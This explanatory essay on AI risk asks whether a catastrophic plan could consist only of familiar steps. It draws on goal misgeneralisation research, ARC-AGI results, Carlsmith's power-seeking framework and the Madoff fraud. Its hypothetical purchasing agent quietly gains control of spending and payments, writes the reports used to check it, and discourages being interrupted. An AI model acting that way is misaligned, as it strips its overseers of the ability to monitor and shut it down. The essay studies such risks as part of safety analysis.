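# Catastrophic AI plans made of individually familiar steps

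## What would it mean for every step of a plan to be familiar?

A catastrophic AI plan is one in which an artificial intelligence system takes control of money, computers or institutions on a scale that people cannot undo. People who warn of such plans often picture a system pursuing a bad goal in circumstances unlike anything in its training. Some machine learning researchers object that neural networks work only on inputs similar to the examples they learned from, so the warnings describe systems that nobody builds. One reply is that a catastrophic plan might consist entirely of familiar steps, such as emails, code changes, purchases and memos of kinds that the system has produced thousands of times. Whether that reply works depends on what "familiar" means, and therefore on how developers train these systems and how the systems act in use.

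### How an agent learns and acts

Most AI agents today are large language models (neural networks that predict text) that developers have connected to software tools. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of training. The model first learns to predict text from a huge fixed collection of writing, much of it from the web, and then to imitate worked examples of good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Early versions scored single answers, but agent training scores sequences of many actions, and the outside world changes and responds between them.

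An agent runs in a loop. It receives an instruction, say to renew an office's software licences within a budget. It outputs an action, which may be a message to a person or a command to a tool, such as a search or a payment. The tool returns an observation, which might be a list of prices or an error message. The agent adds this to its record of the run, then uses the instruction and the record to choose its next action. It continues until it finishes or reaches a limit. It sees only the part of the world that its observations reveal.

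In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models this way. They began with 800 worked examples that each used a single service, then moved to 2,154 practice tasks, most of which required the model to carry information from one service to another. A typical example is booking a restaurant that fits both a flight's arrival time and the hotel's address. The model made eight attempts at each practice task, and automatic checks on the tool outputs and the final records gave each attempt one score. The algorithm then made everything the model had written in an above-average attempt more likely, and everything in a below-average attempt less likely. An email sent partway through an attempt was therefore reinforced or discouraged based on the score for the whole attempt, with no separate grade for the email.

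A model's training distribution is the range of situations and outputs it encountered in training and how often each occurred. For a modern agent, this includes a large part of the written web as well as practice tasks. Leading laboratories disclose little about their own tasks, but published collections suggest that developers are aiming agent training at ordinary office work. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes 16,665 work tasks in 40 domains, including 1,394 in office productivity, 1,237 in finance and payments, 633 in communication and messaging, 275 in commerce, 123 in email and 59 in logistics and supply chains. One task asks the model to write a persuasive memo briefing an investment committee on where to put its capital. Yu and colleagues drew their tasks from a catalogue of services that also covers accounting, software deployment, access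 management and compliance.

### What counts as familiar

A few terms need fixing. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; here the policy is the trained model. A situation is whatever the agent has in front of it when it chooses: the instruction, the record so far and the latest observation. A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions in one run. Its probability is a product, in which s stands for a situation, a for an action and π for the policy:

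P(trajectory) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

The policy supplies the π terms and the world supplies the rest.

Something is in-distribution if it is likely under the training distribution, and out-of-distribution if it is very unlikely. The answer can differ depending on whether the terms are applied to an action, a situation or a trajectory. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on surfaces that were always free of clutter. If a vase is in its way, the arm movement is still in-distribution but the situation is not, and the training data doesn't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral.

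Trajectories add a further complication, because even ordinary ones can be very improbable. Suppose a run has 200 steps and the policy takes each of them with probability 0.9. Even if the environment responds as needed at every step, the chance that the policy takes exactly those 200 actions is 0.9 to the power of 200, which is less than one in a billion. Two hundred steps of honest bookkeeping can be just as improbable, so the low probability alone is no cause for alarm. Calling a trajectory in-distribution therefore has to mean that training contained plenty of trajectories of the same kind, which requires a definition of "kind".

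The same goes for single actions. The thousandth email to a supplier is familiar even though its wording differs from every earlier one. A step is familiar if training covered both that kind of action and the local situation well. Depending on how narrowly we define a kind, anything from every step to no step could count as familiar. A reasonable standard is to treat two cases as the same kind if the model's behaviour carries over from one to the other. For example, a new supplier's invoice is the same kind as the invoices in training if the model handles it just as reliably.

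### An agent that runs a company's purchasing

In a hypothetical example, a company lets an agent run its purchasing and maintain the software that purchasing depends on. Over some months, the agent gains control that nobody meant to give it, in eight steps, each standing for dozens of smaller actions.

| Step | The ordinary work it resembles |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent compares suppliers of a service and recommends one. | Routine procurement, with prices and terms side by side. |
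| 2. It sends the finance director a memo arguing that small orders should not wait for a signature. | A business case for cutting delays. |
| 3. It buys extra computing capacity, within the new limit. | An order inside an approved budget. |
| 4. It writes code that links the ordering software to the payment software. | An integration job of the kind that software teams do every month. |
| 5. It emails an administrator to ask for another department's supplier records. | An access request, with a true reason: some invoices do not match. |
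| 6. It engages an outside contractor to maintain the linked systems. | Contracting out maintenance. |
| 7. It replaces several long monthly reports with one short summary, which it writes. | Tidying up paperwork that few people read. |
| 8. It drafts a continuity plan under which other departments rely on its systems, and advises against interrupting them. | Planning for outages. |

Each person along the way approved one sensible step, but by the end the agent controls the spending and the payment software, and it writes the report people would use to see what it has spent. The company cannot switch it off without halting its own business.

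The purchasing office example would not be a catastrophe at one firm, but the same pattern would be far more serious inside a power company or a weapons maker, or in thousands of firms at once.

Much of the setting already exists. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that Amazon now lets companies give agents a budget for buying and setting up software, with rules about which purchases are referred to a person. The Amazon executive in charge gave roughly the argument used in step 2, that someone who asks an agent for a website should not have to approve its choice of a sign-in service. An executive at a compliance firm told Shao that deals of seven figures or more will always involve a human. Step 6 also has a precedent. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes cafés and shops where the start-up Andon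 Labs has put a lead agent in charge of other agents that handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

These agents still make mistakes. When about 25 journalists sent orders to one of Andon's agents, it recorded purchases it had not made. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent ran small shops in the AI company's offices and did its own research on suppliers, but it had no access to payments, so a human checked every purchase. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a staff member as its security officer at $10 an hour, but backed down when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

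### Four places where novelty can sit

Something in the purchasing story is clearly new. It could be an action, the local situation in which the agent takes it, the whole sequence of actions, or the opportunity that the sequence creates.

Every action in the table is of a familiar kind. For example, a model that writes good access requests needs no further skill to request supplier records, whatever that request later leads to. A plan that depended on inventing an unheard-of machine would be different, because the action itself would be unlike anything in training.

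Local situations can be just as ordinary. At step 5 the agent has an unmatched invoice, the name of an administrator and a written policy on access, a combination that comes up in offices every week. But an agent chooses each action based on its whole record of the run, so if the record holds everything since step 1, the model's input contains the entire odd history. How local a situation is therefore depends on how the agent is engineered. In *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents*, the runs average about 32 steps and 76,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At that rate, a record of 262,144 tokens, the longest used to train the paper's models, fills up after about 110 steps, and even a million tokens would last for only about 415. Months of purchasing have to be split into many runs, with notes or summaries passed between them, and most of those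 runs can start from a situation that looks ordinary. An agent's earlier actions do affect which situations it meets later, and researchers track that drift with the occupancy measure, a tally of how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there.

The whole sequence is less familiar than its steps. The practice tasks of Yu and colleagues average between 5 and 14 turns, while the purchasing plan takes hundreds of actions, and no scoring rule ever rewarded that combination of actions as a whole. The pattern is not entirely absent from training, since the web has many stories about clerks who made themselves irreplaceable. But reading about such a clerk is very different from practising what the clerk did, and it is hard to see why any developer would set eight months of quiet accumulation as an exercise.

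After step 8, the agent also has new opportunities, such as redirecting the company's spending with nobody in a position to stop it. Developers can simulate that kind of power, but they can hardly hand over the real thing for practice. Plaut treats the move from "under supervision" to "outside of supervision" as a critical distribution shift, because a model that behaved well only while people were watching would change its conduct at that point. Even then, the agent may need no new kind of action. It can use its position by placing an order, much as it did at step 3, though the order can now do more.

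Each action in a plan, and each local situation the model faces along the way, can be of a kind that training covered well, even if the opportunity, the combination of steps and the outcome are new. The question is whether a model could carry out a harmful long-range plan when only those things are new.

### Plans, and harm that nobody planned

The question concerns plans that a model pursues, meaning that its choice of steps depends on where they lead. The same eight steps could also happen without any plan. An agent might make each change because it was the reasonable thing to do that week, and the company might gradually develop a dependence that neither the agent nor anyone else was aiming for. Plaut describes a related case, in which several agents cause harm by interacting although each behaves safely on its own, and he does not count it as a failure to generalise from training. Such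 harms may turn out to be common, but they do not affect the novelty objection, which is directed at claims about models that pursue goals.

The two cases could look identical from the outside, even in the logs, until something goes wrong. If the finance director turns down the memo at step 2, an agent without a plan goes back to collecting signatures, while an agent with a plan looks for another way to gain the same control. That way may also consist of emails.

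## What does the objection from novelty claim?

Critics who raise the novelty objection are responding to the argument that a model may learn the wrong goal in training and behave well as long as the wrong goal and the right one call for the same actions. When circumstances change, it may pursue the wrong goal with all its skill. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and usually illustrate it with a simple video game.

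### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to jump over obstacles and dodge enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it from the pixels on the screen. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. A program generated the levels, so a network could not succeed by memorising a few routes. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. According to Plaut, an agent trained this way collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training.

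The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. It had learned something like "move right". In training, that rule and "get the coin" had led to the same behaviour and score, so the scores could not show which one the agent had learned. Further tests fit "move right" better than "move to the wall".

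An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so the raw success rate overstates how well it pursues the coin. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports repeating the experiment with 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps of training. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, the small gap may simply be because training taught the agent to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

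When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

Another of the games is closer to the worry about AI systems that accumulate power. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward.

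### From a coin to a catastrophe

Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective, R. The behavioural objective, R′, is the reward that the agent's conduct appears to maximise. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent scores low on R in a new environment because it is capably pursuing R′. To separate capable pursuit from mere malfunction, they compare two explanations of a run, which they write as τ:

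P(τ if the system is an agent) = sum over rewards R of P(τ | R) × P(R)

P(τ if the system is a device) = sum over fixed rules d of P(τ | d) × P(d)

The first line is a sum over the rewards the system might be pursuing. Each term is the probability of the run given that reward, weighted by how plausible the reward was beforehand. The second line is the same kind of sum over fixed rules that do not aim at anything. If test scores are low and the runs are on average more probable if an agent produced them than if a fixed rule did, the case counts as goal misgeneralisation. Nobody can compute these sums for a large network, so the researchers checked the definition in a small grid world.

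They name two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some stand-in goal must correlate with the intended one in training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions easy to meet and give humans as an example. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people mostly care about things like food and love.

The distinction matters for safety because an agent that loses its skills in a new environment can cause only accidents, while one that keeps its skills but has the wrong goal can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Langosco and colleagues say that an advanced AI that competently pursues the wrong goal may seek power or deceive its operators, since both are useful for many goals, and might stop people from shutting it down. Whether training tends to produce harmful goals is a separate dispute, in which Nora Belrose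 and Quintin Pope reject arguments based on counting the goals a model might have learned.

The novelty objection to this reasoning comes in three versions:

- **Competence:** models fail at the unfamiliar, so a system in strange circumstances would blunder and could not carry out a takeover.
- **Coverage:** a model that behaved well in training will also behave well in use, wherever training covered the situation.
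- **Dependence:** arguments for catastrophic risk need a model to pursue goals out of distribution, so they do not apply to a system that stays within its training distribution.

People often treat the competence and coverage versions as the same objection, but they can conflict. Someone who holds the competence version expects a model to lose its skills outside its training. The CoinRun agent kept its skills, and someone who holds the coverage version can accept that because the coin had moved.

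### Chollet's case against language models

François Chollet is the best-known proponent of the competence version. He created the Keras programming library and co-founded ARC Prize, which runs tests of machine reasoning. In a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his blog, Chollet wrote that language models "work via memorization and interpolation". He thought this could be tremendously useful for automating known tasks, "as long as you don't need to adapt to novelty". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path* reports that he has compared skill to travelling on an existing road network, and intelligence to building roads to places that have none.

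If he is right, an AI takeover looks unlikely. Nobody has carried one out, so a model would have no stored method to retrieve, and it could not work one out. CoinRun would be weak evidence against his view, because the test levels had the same kinds of gaps and enemies as the training levels.

This version of the objection relies heavily on the word "interpolation", which has a strict definition. Take a set of data points x₁ to x_N. Their convex hull is every point that one can reach by averaging them with some set of weights:

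x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

The hull of a set of dots on paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. On the strict definition, a prediction is interpolation if its point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that on this definition neural networks almost never interpolate. An image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates, one for each pixel. A new image falls outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training image in at least one direction, which nearly always happens when there are hundreds of dimensions.

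The objection draws on a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points chosen uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the convex hull of N earlier points (the smallest convex shape containing them) goes to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above it. This threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100 and about 6 × 10²⁷ for d = 200.

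Real images behave the same way. The researchers measured what share of the test images in three standard collections fell inside the hull of the training images, and the share dropped exponentially as they took more pixels into account. They then repeated the test using a trained network's internal description of each image, a list of 512 numbers. When they picked 10 of those numbers at random, at least 90% of test images were inside the hull. With 30 numbers, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for the two collections of photographs. Networks still classify images outside the hull very well. On the strict definition, every useful image network therefore extrapolates nearly all the time, and the claim that networks only interpolate is false.

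Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that Balestriero and colleagues had computed the hull in the wrong space. For example, two neurons might each respond most strongly to a different position along a line, and less strongly farther from it. As a stimulus moves along the line, the pair of responses traces a curve. A stimulus halfway along is between the two ends, but the responses to it lie off the straight line joining the responses at the ends, so the strict definition puts it outside the hull.

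Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, then took the activity of the last layer before the output, which had 128 neurons in each case. A second network learned to compress that activity into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in this compressed space the vast majority of test images did fall inside the hull. With 16 numbers only about half did, which made it possible to compare images inside and outside the hull. Being inside was an unreliable guide to whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance from the nearest training example was a much better guide. The closer the image was, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, whether or not it fell inside the hull.

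Bonnasse-Gahot concluded that these networks do interpolate, in the sense that they work well near their training data and badly far from it. This supports the claim that networks interpolate but makes it much less reassuring, because nearness is measured in a space that the network itself learned. Two invoices with hardly a word in common can be close together in that space, as can two CoinRun levels that differ only in where the coin is. The agent's mistake was to treat those levels alike. Even if we know that a network interpolates, we can predict little about which tasks it will fail at, and nothing about which goal it will pursue when it succeeds. Both sets of experiments also used image classifiers, which give a single answer, so they are weak evidence about language models that take hundreds of actions.

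### How the competence version fared in 2026

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure adaptation to novelty. Each puzzle is new to whoever takes the test and needs very little prior knowledge, so stored answers should not help. The results supported him for several years, with scores on ARC-AGI-1 rising only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

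Chollet (2025) later narrowed his criticism to large-scale pretraining, which he wrote had "plateaued on true generalization" in the abstract of a workshop talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*. Pretraining is only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so this claim doesn't rule out true generalization by systems like o3, which also reason at length before they answer.

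ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. A recurring failure in the replays was that a model correctly identified what a single move did but misinterpreted the game as a whole.

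Six months after the launch, the scores were very different. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, from its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from a news story, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. They depend on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

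| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | below 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Some early coverage compared the 99.9% and 7.8% scores, though they came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this but still called the like-for-like jump from 7.8% to 62.7% enormous. As of early December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard harness, at 81.2%.

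How GPT-6 Astra played matters more for the competence version than its score does, because its play is hard to describe as retrieval. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of moves that successful players needed on each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than that on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Brute-force search would have used far more moves. Astra also wrote down the rules of each game in its notes, in a shorthand it made up as it played, and used those rules to plan.

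A defender of the competence version could answer that laboratories have since trained their models on many small games, so a new game is no longer an unfamiliar kind of task. That may be true, but if a familiar kind can include a game whose controls, rules and aim the player has never met, it can also include most of what a capable person does in an unfamiliar job. A model that could handle everything of a familiar kind could then handle a great deal, and the objection would no longer support its conclusion.

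ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. It points out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. But at the launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet saw only two positions. Either general intelligence is possible and such a system will eventually solve the test, or AI is an automation tool that will always need human help with every new task. A model that solves the games without help rules out the second position.

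Mathematics gives a harder test, because no one can retrieve the answer to an unsolved problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems. Faisal mentions two results from the past year. One is OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The other is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, by Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

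Sceptics now tend to accept results like these and argue that AI's limits lie beyond them. Collins, a sociologist of science, does so in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, written a few days after OpenAI reported its work on Navier-Stokes. He accepts that a computer can make discoveries beyond human reach in a "closed space", with clean data or fixed rules. But he argues that science also requires people to agree on what counts as data, and that to do this they must belong to a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems. His example is BACON, a program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws in the 1980s. It found the pattern in data that already fitted those laws, and had no part in collecting the data or separating it from noise.

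There is evidence for a limit of roughly this sort. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that models had failed to match a training method people had recently invented. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, due in early 2027, will target an "invention gap" with tasks that call for new ideas.

So the competence version's strong claim, that models cannot adapt to novelty, is no longer tenable. The weaker claim that models are worse than the best people at inventing new methods and concepts may still be true, but it would reassure us only about plans that need an invention, and the purchasing agent did not need one.

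### The coverage version

Plaut states the coverage version most clearly. He reasons that a system presumably did nothing bad in training, or nobody would have deployed it. If it does something bad later, that is "likely due to differences between the training and deployment environments". Plaut offers this as a reason to do safety research, but the objectors draw their own conclusion from it.

Plaut can point to many real cases. Networks that had learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A self-driving car struck a pedestrian partly because it failed to identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk. Plaut concludes that developers can never cover every situation in advance, so systems need to recognise unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. An objector can draw a more reassuring conclusion from the same premise: if misbehaviour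 comes from differences between training and use, a model that handles the kinds of emails and orders it was trained on should be safe.

Plaut calls his argument simplified and lists exceptions. Some faults are present in training, but developers miss them because they are rare or the testing was poor. Developers find other faults and decide to accept them. He also excludes most privacy problems and harms that arise only between agents.

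Rare faults are a bigger exception than they may appear. Suppose a model does something harmful in one run out of a million, and testers examine 100,000 runs. The chance that they see no harmful runs is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. If customers then start 100 million runs, about 100 will be harmful, all in situations that training covered well.

"Behaved well" also refers only to what developers can observe and score in training, and by that measure the CoinRun agent had an excellent record. A good record in familiar situations is a fair reason to expect the same outward behaviour in similar ones, but it does not show that the behaviour came from the goal the developers intended.

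The biggest difficulty is that even a slight difference between training and deployment may count as novel. Plaut counts the end of supervision as a critical shift, but an unsupervised office can look exactly like a supervised one, except that nobody will read the logs. In CoinRun, a small yellow object was in a different place, and Plaut and his collaborators found that several standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better there than chance. If such slight differences can change what a model does, the coverage version is probably true but offers little protection, because deployment always differs from training in some small way. To offer real reassurance, an objector has to claim that only large, obvious differences matter, and CoinRun is a counterexample.

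### The dependence version

The dependence version is a claim about what the argument for risk needs, not a prediction about how models behave. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation supports it. They call goal misgeneralisation a kind of out-of-distribution failure, and their definition begins with an assumption "that the agent is deployed out-of-distribution". By this definition, goal misgeneralisation cannot occur without a distribution shift. An objector can add that the problem seems easy to fix, since placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels removed much of it.

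Slightly varying the training tasks does not always fix the problem. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied its position within a region around that corner, agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. The researchers also knew which stand-in goal they needed to rule out in CoinRun. A developer who does not know what a model has learned instead of the intended goal cannot know which feature of the training tasks to vary.

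The claim that risk arguments need "out-of-distribution behaviour" also leaves open what has to be unfamiliar. In CoinRun, the actions were certainly familiar, since the agent had run right and jumped over gaps in level after level. Training had also thoroughly covered complete runs of that kind, from the left edge to the right. The agent didn't take up a new goal when the coin moved. As far as anyone can tell, it had been following "move right" throughout training and earning full reward. Only the coin's position was new, and it mattered because moving right and getting the coin now required different actions.

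CoinRun supports a modest form of the dependence version, because the stand-in goal did no damage until a change made it lead to different actions than the intended goal. This does not show that the change must always be in the agent's surroundings. Two goals might lead an agent to send the same email today and differ only in what the agent means to do with the reply.

Another gap in the definition is that it counts a case as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent's reward is low. If the purchasing agent compared suppliers fairly, wrote sound code and kept within its budget, it would score well on each job by the sort of measure developers use in training. By that measure, its behaviour would not count as goal misgeneralisation, however much control it had gained.

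## How does the argument from familiar steps go?

The argument from familiar steps, which answers the novelty objection, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some sequences of ordinary actions lead to catastrophic outcomes.
2. For at least one of those sequences, training covered every kind of action in it and every kind of local situation in which the action comes up.
3. A model can choose and order those actions because of where they lead.
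4. Therefore, a model could carry out a catastrophic plan without taking any unfamiliar action.

All three premises are empirical. Premise 1 is about how much damage institutions let someone do through normal channels. Premise 2 is about what developers put into training. It refers to the same sequences as premise 1 because an action can be ordinary for people without being ordinary for a model. People walk round warehouses and read their colleagues' faces every day, but a language model has had no practice at either. If every route to catastrophe required such an action, the conclusion would not follow.

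Premise 3 is about skill, and it does not follow from premise 2. Someone can know how every chess piece moves and still lose every game. Similarly, a model might write excellent memos and code without being able to use them for a distant purpose. The argument therefore depends on evidence about whether models can combine skills they learned separately.

The conclusion says only that such a plan is possible. Its probability depends on three things:

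P(catastrophe by such a plan) = P(a model adopts the plan) × P(it has the skill to carry the plan out, if it adopts it) × P(nobody stops it, if it has both the plan and the skill)

The competence version of the novelty objection puts the second factor close to zero because models supposedly fail at unfamiliar tasks, while the coverage version puts the first factor close to zero because models supposedly behave well in situations their training covered. The argument from familiar steps is meant to show that novelty doesn't justify either estimate. Either factor could still be low for other reasons, and the argument doesn't address the third factor.

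### From the parts to the whole

Someone might find the purchasing agent reassuring because its developers tested the model on supplier comparisons, memos, orders and access requests, and it behaved well on all of them. This person might reason that the eight-step plan contains only these kinds of tasks, so training covered the plan and the model will behave well there too.

This is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must have a property because its parts have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs it with the fallacy of division, the same mistake made from the whole to the parts. Some properties do carry over from parts to whole, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman called these "expansive". The website Fallacy Files gives the example of visibility, since if you can see every part of a thing, you can see the thing. Invisibility does not carry over, because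 atoms are too small to see but make up everything we can see.

Training can cover every kind of action in a plan while covering only a tiny fraction of the sequences those actions can form. As a rough estimate, if training thoroughly covered 1,000 kinds of action, these could form 1,000⁸, or 10²⁴, different sequences of eight. Even a billion training runs, each with a different sequence, would cover only one in 10¹⁵ of them.

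One objection is that a model can behave well in a sequence it has never practised, because good behaviour generalises. That may be true, but tests of the individual jobs cannot establish it. Palomar College's *Distributive Fallacy* illustrates the point with a carburettor that works perfectly but is useless in the wrong car.

Harmlessness is not expansive either. Raising the agent's spending limit is fairly safe if somebody reads the monthly reports, and shortening the reports is fairly safe if the limit is low. A manager could sensibly approve either change, but together they let the agent spend a lot of money with little scrutiny. Testing one change at a time, however carefully, would miss this.

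People who worry about AI can make the same mistake. They would commit a fallacy of composition if they argued that a model can carry out the whole plan because it can carry out each step, which is why the argument needs premise 3. The dependence version of the novelty objection risks a fallacy of division. A company that has lost control of its own spending to a machine is a new kind of outcome, but that doesn't mean any of the actions that led to it were new. Some step might still have to be unprecedented, but showing that would take an argument about the steps themselves.

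### What makes a string of actions a plan

A string of actions becomes a plan because of how the agent chose them. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts an AI system as trying to take over the world only if it actively chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover. He says the same framework fits milder kinds of power-seeking, such as gathering resources or interfering with attempts to shut the system down. The purchasing agent's plan is of this milder kind.

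The memo about signatures at step 2 may be sound advice, and the agent may have written it partly for that reason. It still belongs to a plan if the agent also wrote it because a higher limit would let it buy computing capacity later. An agent can therefore have a good reason for every step of a harmful plan, and it might be able to give those reasons without lying.

Carlsmith lists four abilities or habits that a system needs for this. First, it must be able to search for plans, compare them and carry one out. Second, it must use that ability to decide what to do in the case at hand. A language model might be able to work out where an email will lead and still write it without doing so. Third, it must behave coherently enough to stick to the plan, unlike people who resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. Fourth, its search must include plans for taking over, so it needs to know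 enough about the world to notice them.

None of these conditions calls for an unusual email or a strange purchase. They concern how the system chooses among ordinary ones.

Carlsmith adds two conditions on what the system wants. It must care about causing some outcome in the world, and it must care about a period long enough for the plan to work. If you want coffee in the next five minutes, a takeover that needs a month won't help. The purchasing plan takes months, so an agent trying to hit an annual savings target might have a reason to start it, but an agent that cared only about its current order would have none.

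He expects developers to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because customers want them. A system that can finish a week-long coding project or run a company has to plan and follow through. He is less sure about the time horizon. Commercial tasks give developers a reason to build systems that care about the next year, but not systems that care about the whole future. This supports premise 3 only indirectly, since it concerns what developers are trying to build.

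In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives one reason for doubt. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes of the form "if X, then Y". It could reliably tidy a house or run a social media account, but it wouldn't look for new ways to tidy the house. Grace calls systems of this general sort "weak pseudo-agents" and thinks customers may often prefer them, much as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways.

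A purchasing agent built like this might take all eight steps if each happened to match one of its reflexes, but it would have no plan. But reflexes are less useful for harder jobs. A company that tells its agent to cut costs by a fifth, without saying how, is asking it to find methods that nobody has written down. So companies can rely less on Grace's point as they use agents more for open-ended goals.

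Another of Carlsmith's points suggests that the plan is less likely. He thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely on a system so capable that it could take over easily and in many ways. If such a system were averse to lying, for example, it could find a way that involved no lying. A model that was reliable only at familiar actions would have fewer ways to gain control, and when there are only a few, an aversion can block all of them. If the purchasing agent were firmly unwilling to make its own work harder to check, it might be unable to get past step 7.

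### A fraud made of paperwork

The fraud of Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, is evidence for premise 1. He took money from clients to invest, reported profits on trades that never happened, and used clients' deposits to pay withdrawals. According to *Justice Department's 10th Distribution Brings Total Provided to Over $4.3B*, the fraud went on for decades, and a compensation fund has since paid more than $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims in 127 countries.

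Much of the daily work of Madoff's fraud was clerical. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Former Employees Of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities Found Guilty* (2014) describes what the jury heard. Two employees who managed client accounts looked up old share prices in the *Wall Street Journal* and on Bloomberg, then made up trades at those prices that would produce the return Madoff had already chosen. The director of operations ordered false entries in the firm's ledger. Two programmers wrote software that filled trading records with random details and invented times. Prosecutors said the fraud had begun by the early 1970s, and it came to light only in December 2008.

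The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers, examined Madoff's firm in 2004 and again in 2005 after receiving detailed warnings. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) found that the examiners had taken Madoff's word on how he carried out his trades, although his story kept changing. He told them that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". The first team drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for independent trading data, but never sent it.

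The examiners had not compared the firm's records with those of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps the central record of who holds which shares, but the Inspector General's reviewers later did. For 26 January 2005, the firm's paperwork for a single client fund showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies, while DTC's records showed the firm holding 90,200 shares in those companies, about 400 times fewer. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that when the scheme collapsed, confirming the fraud took "a few days" and "a phone call to DTC".

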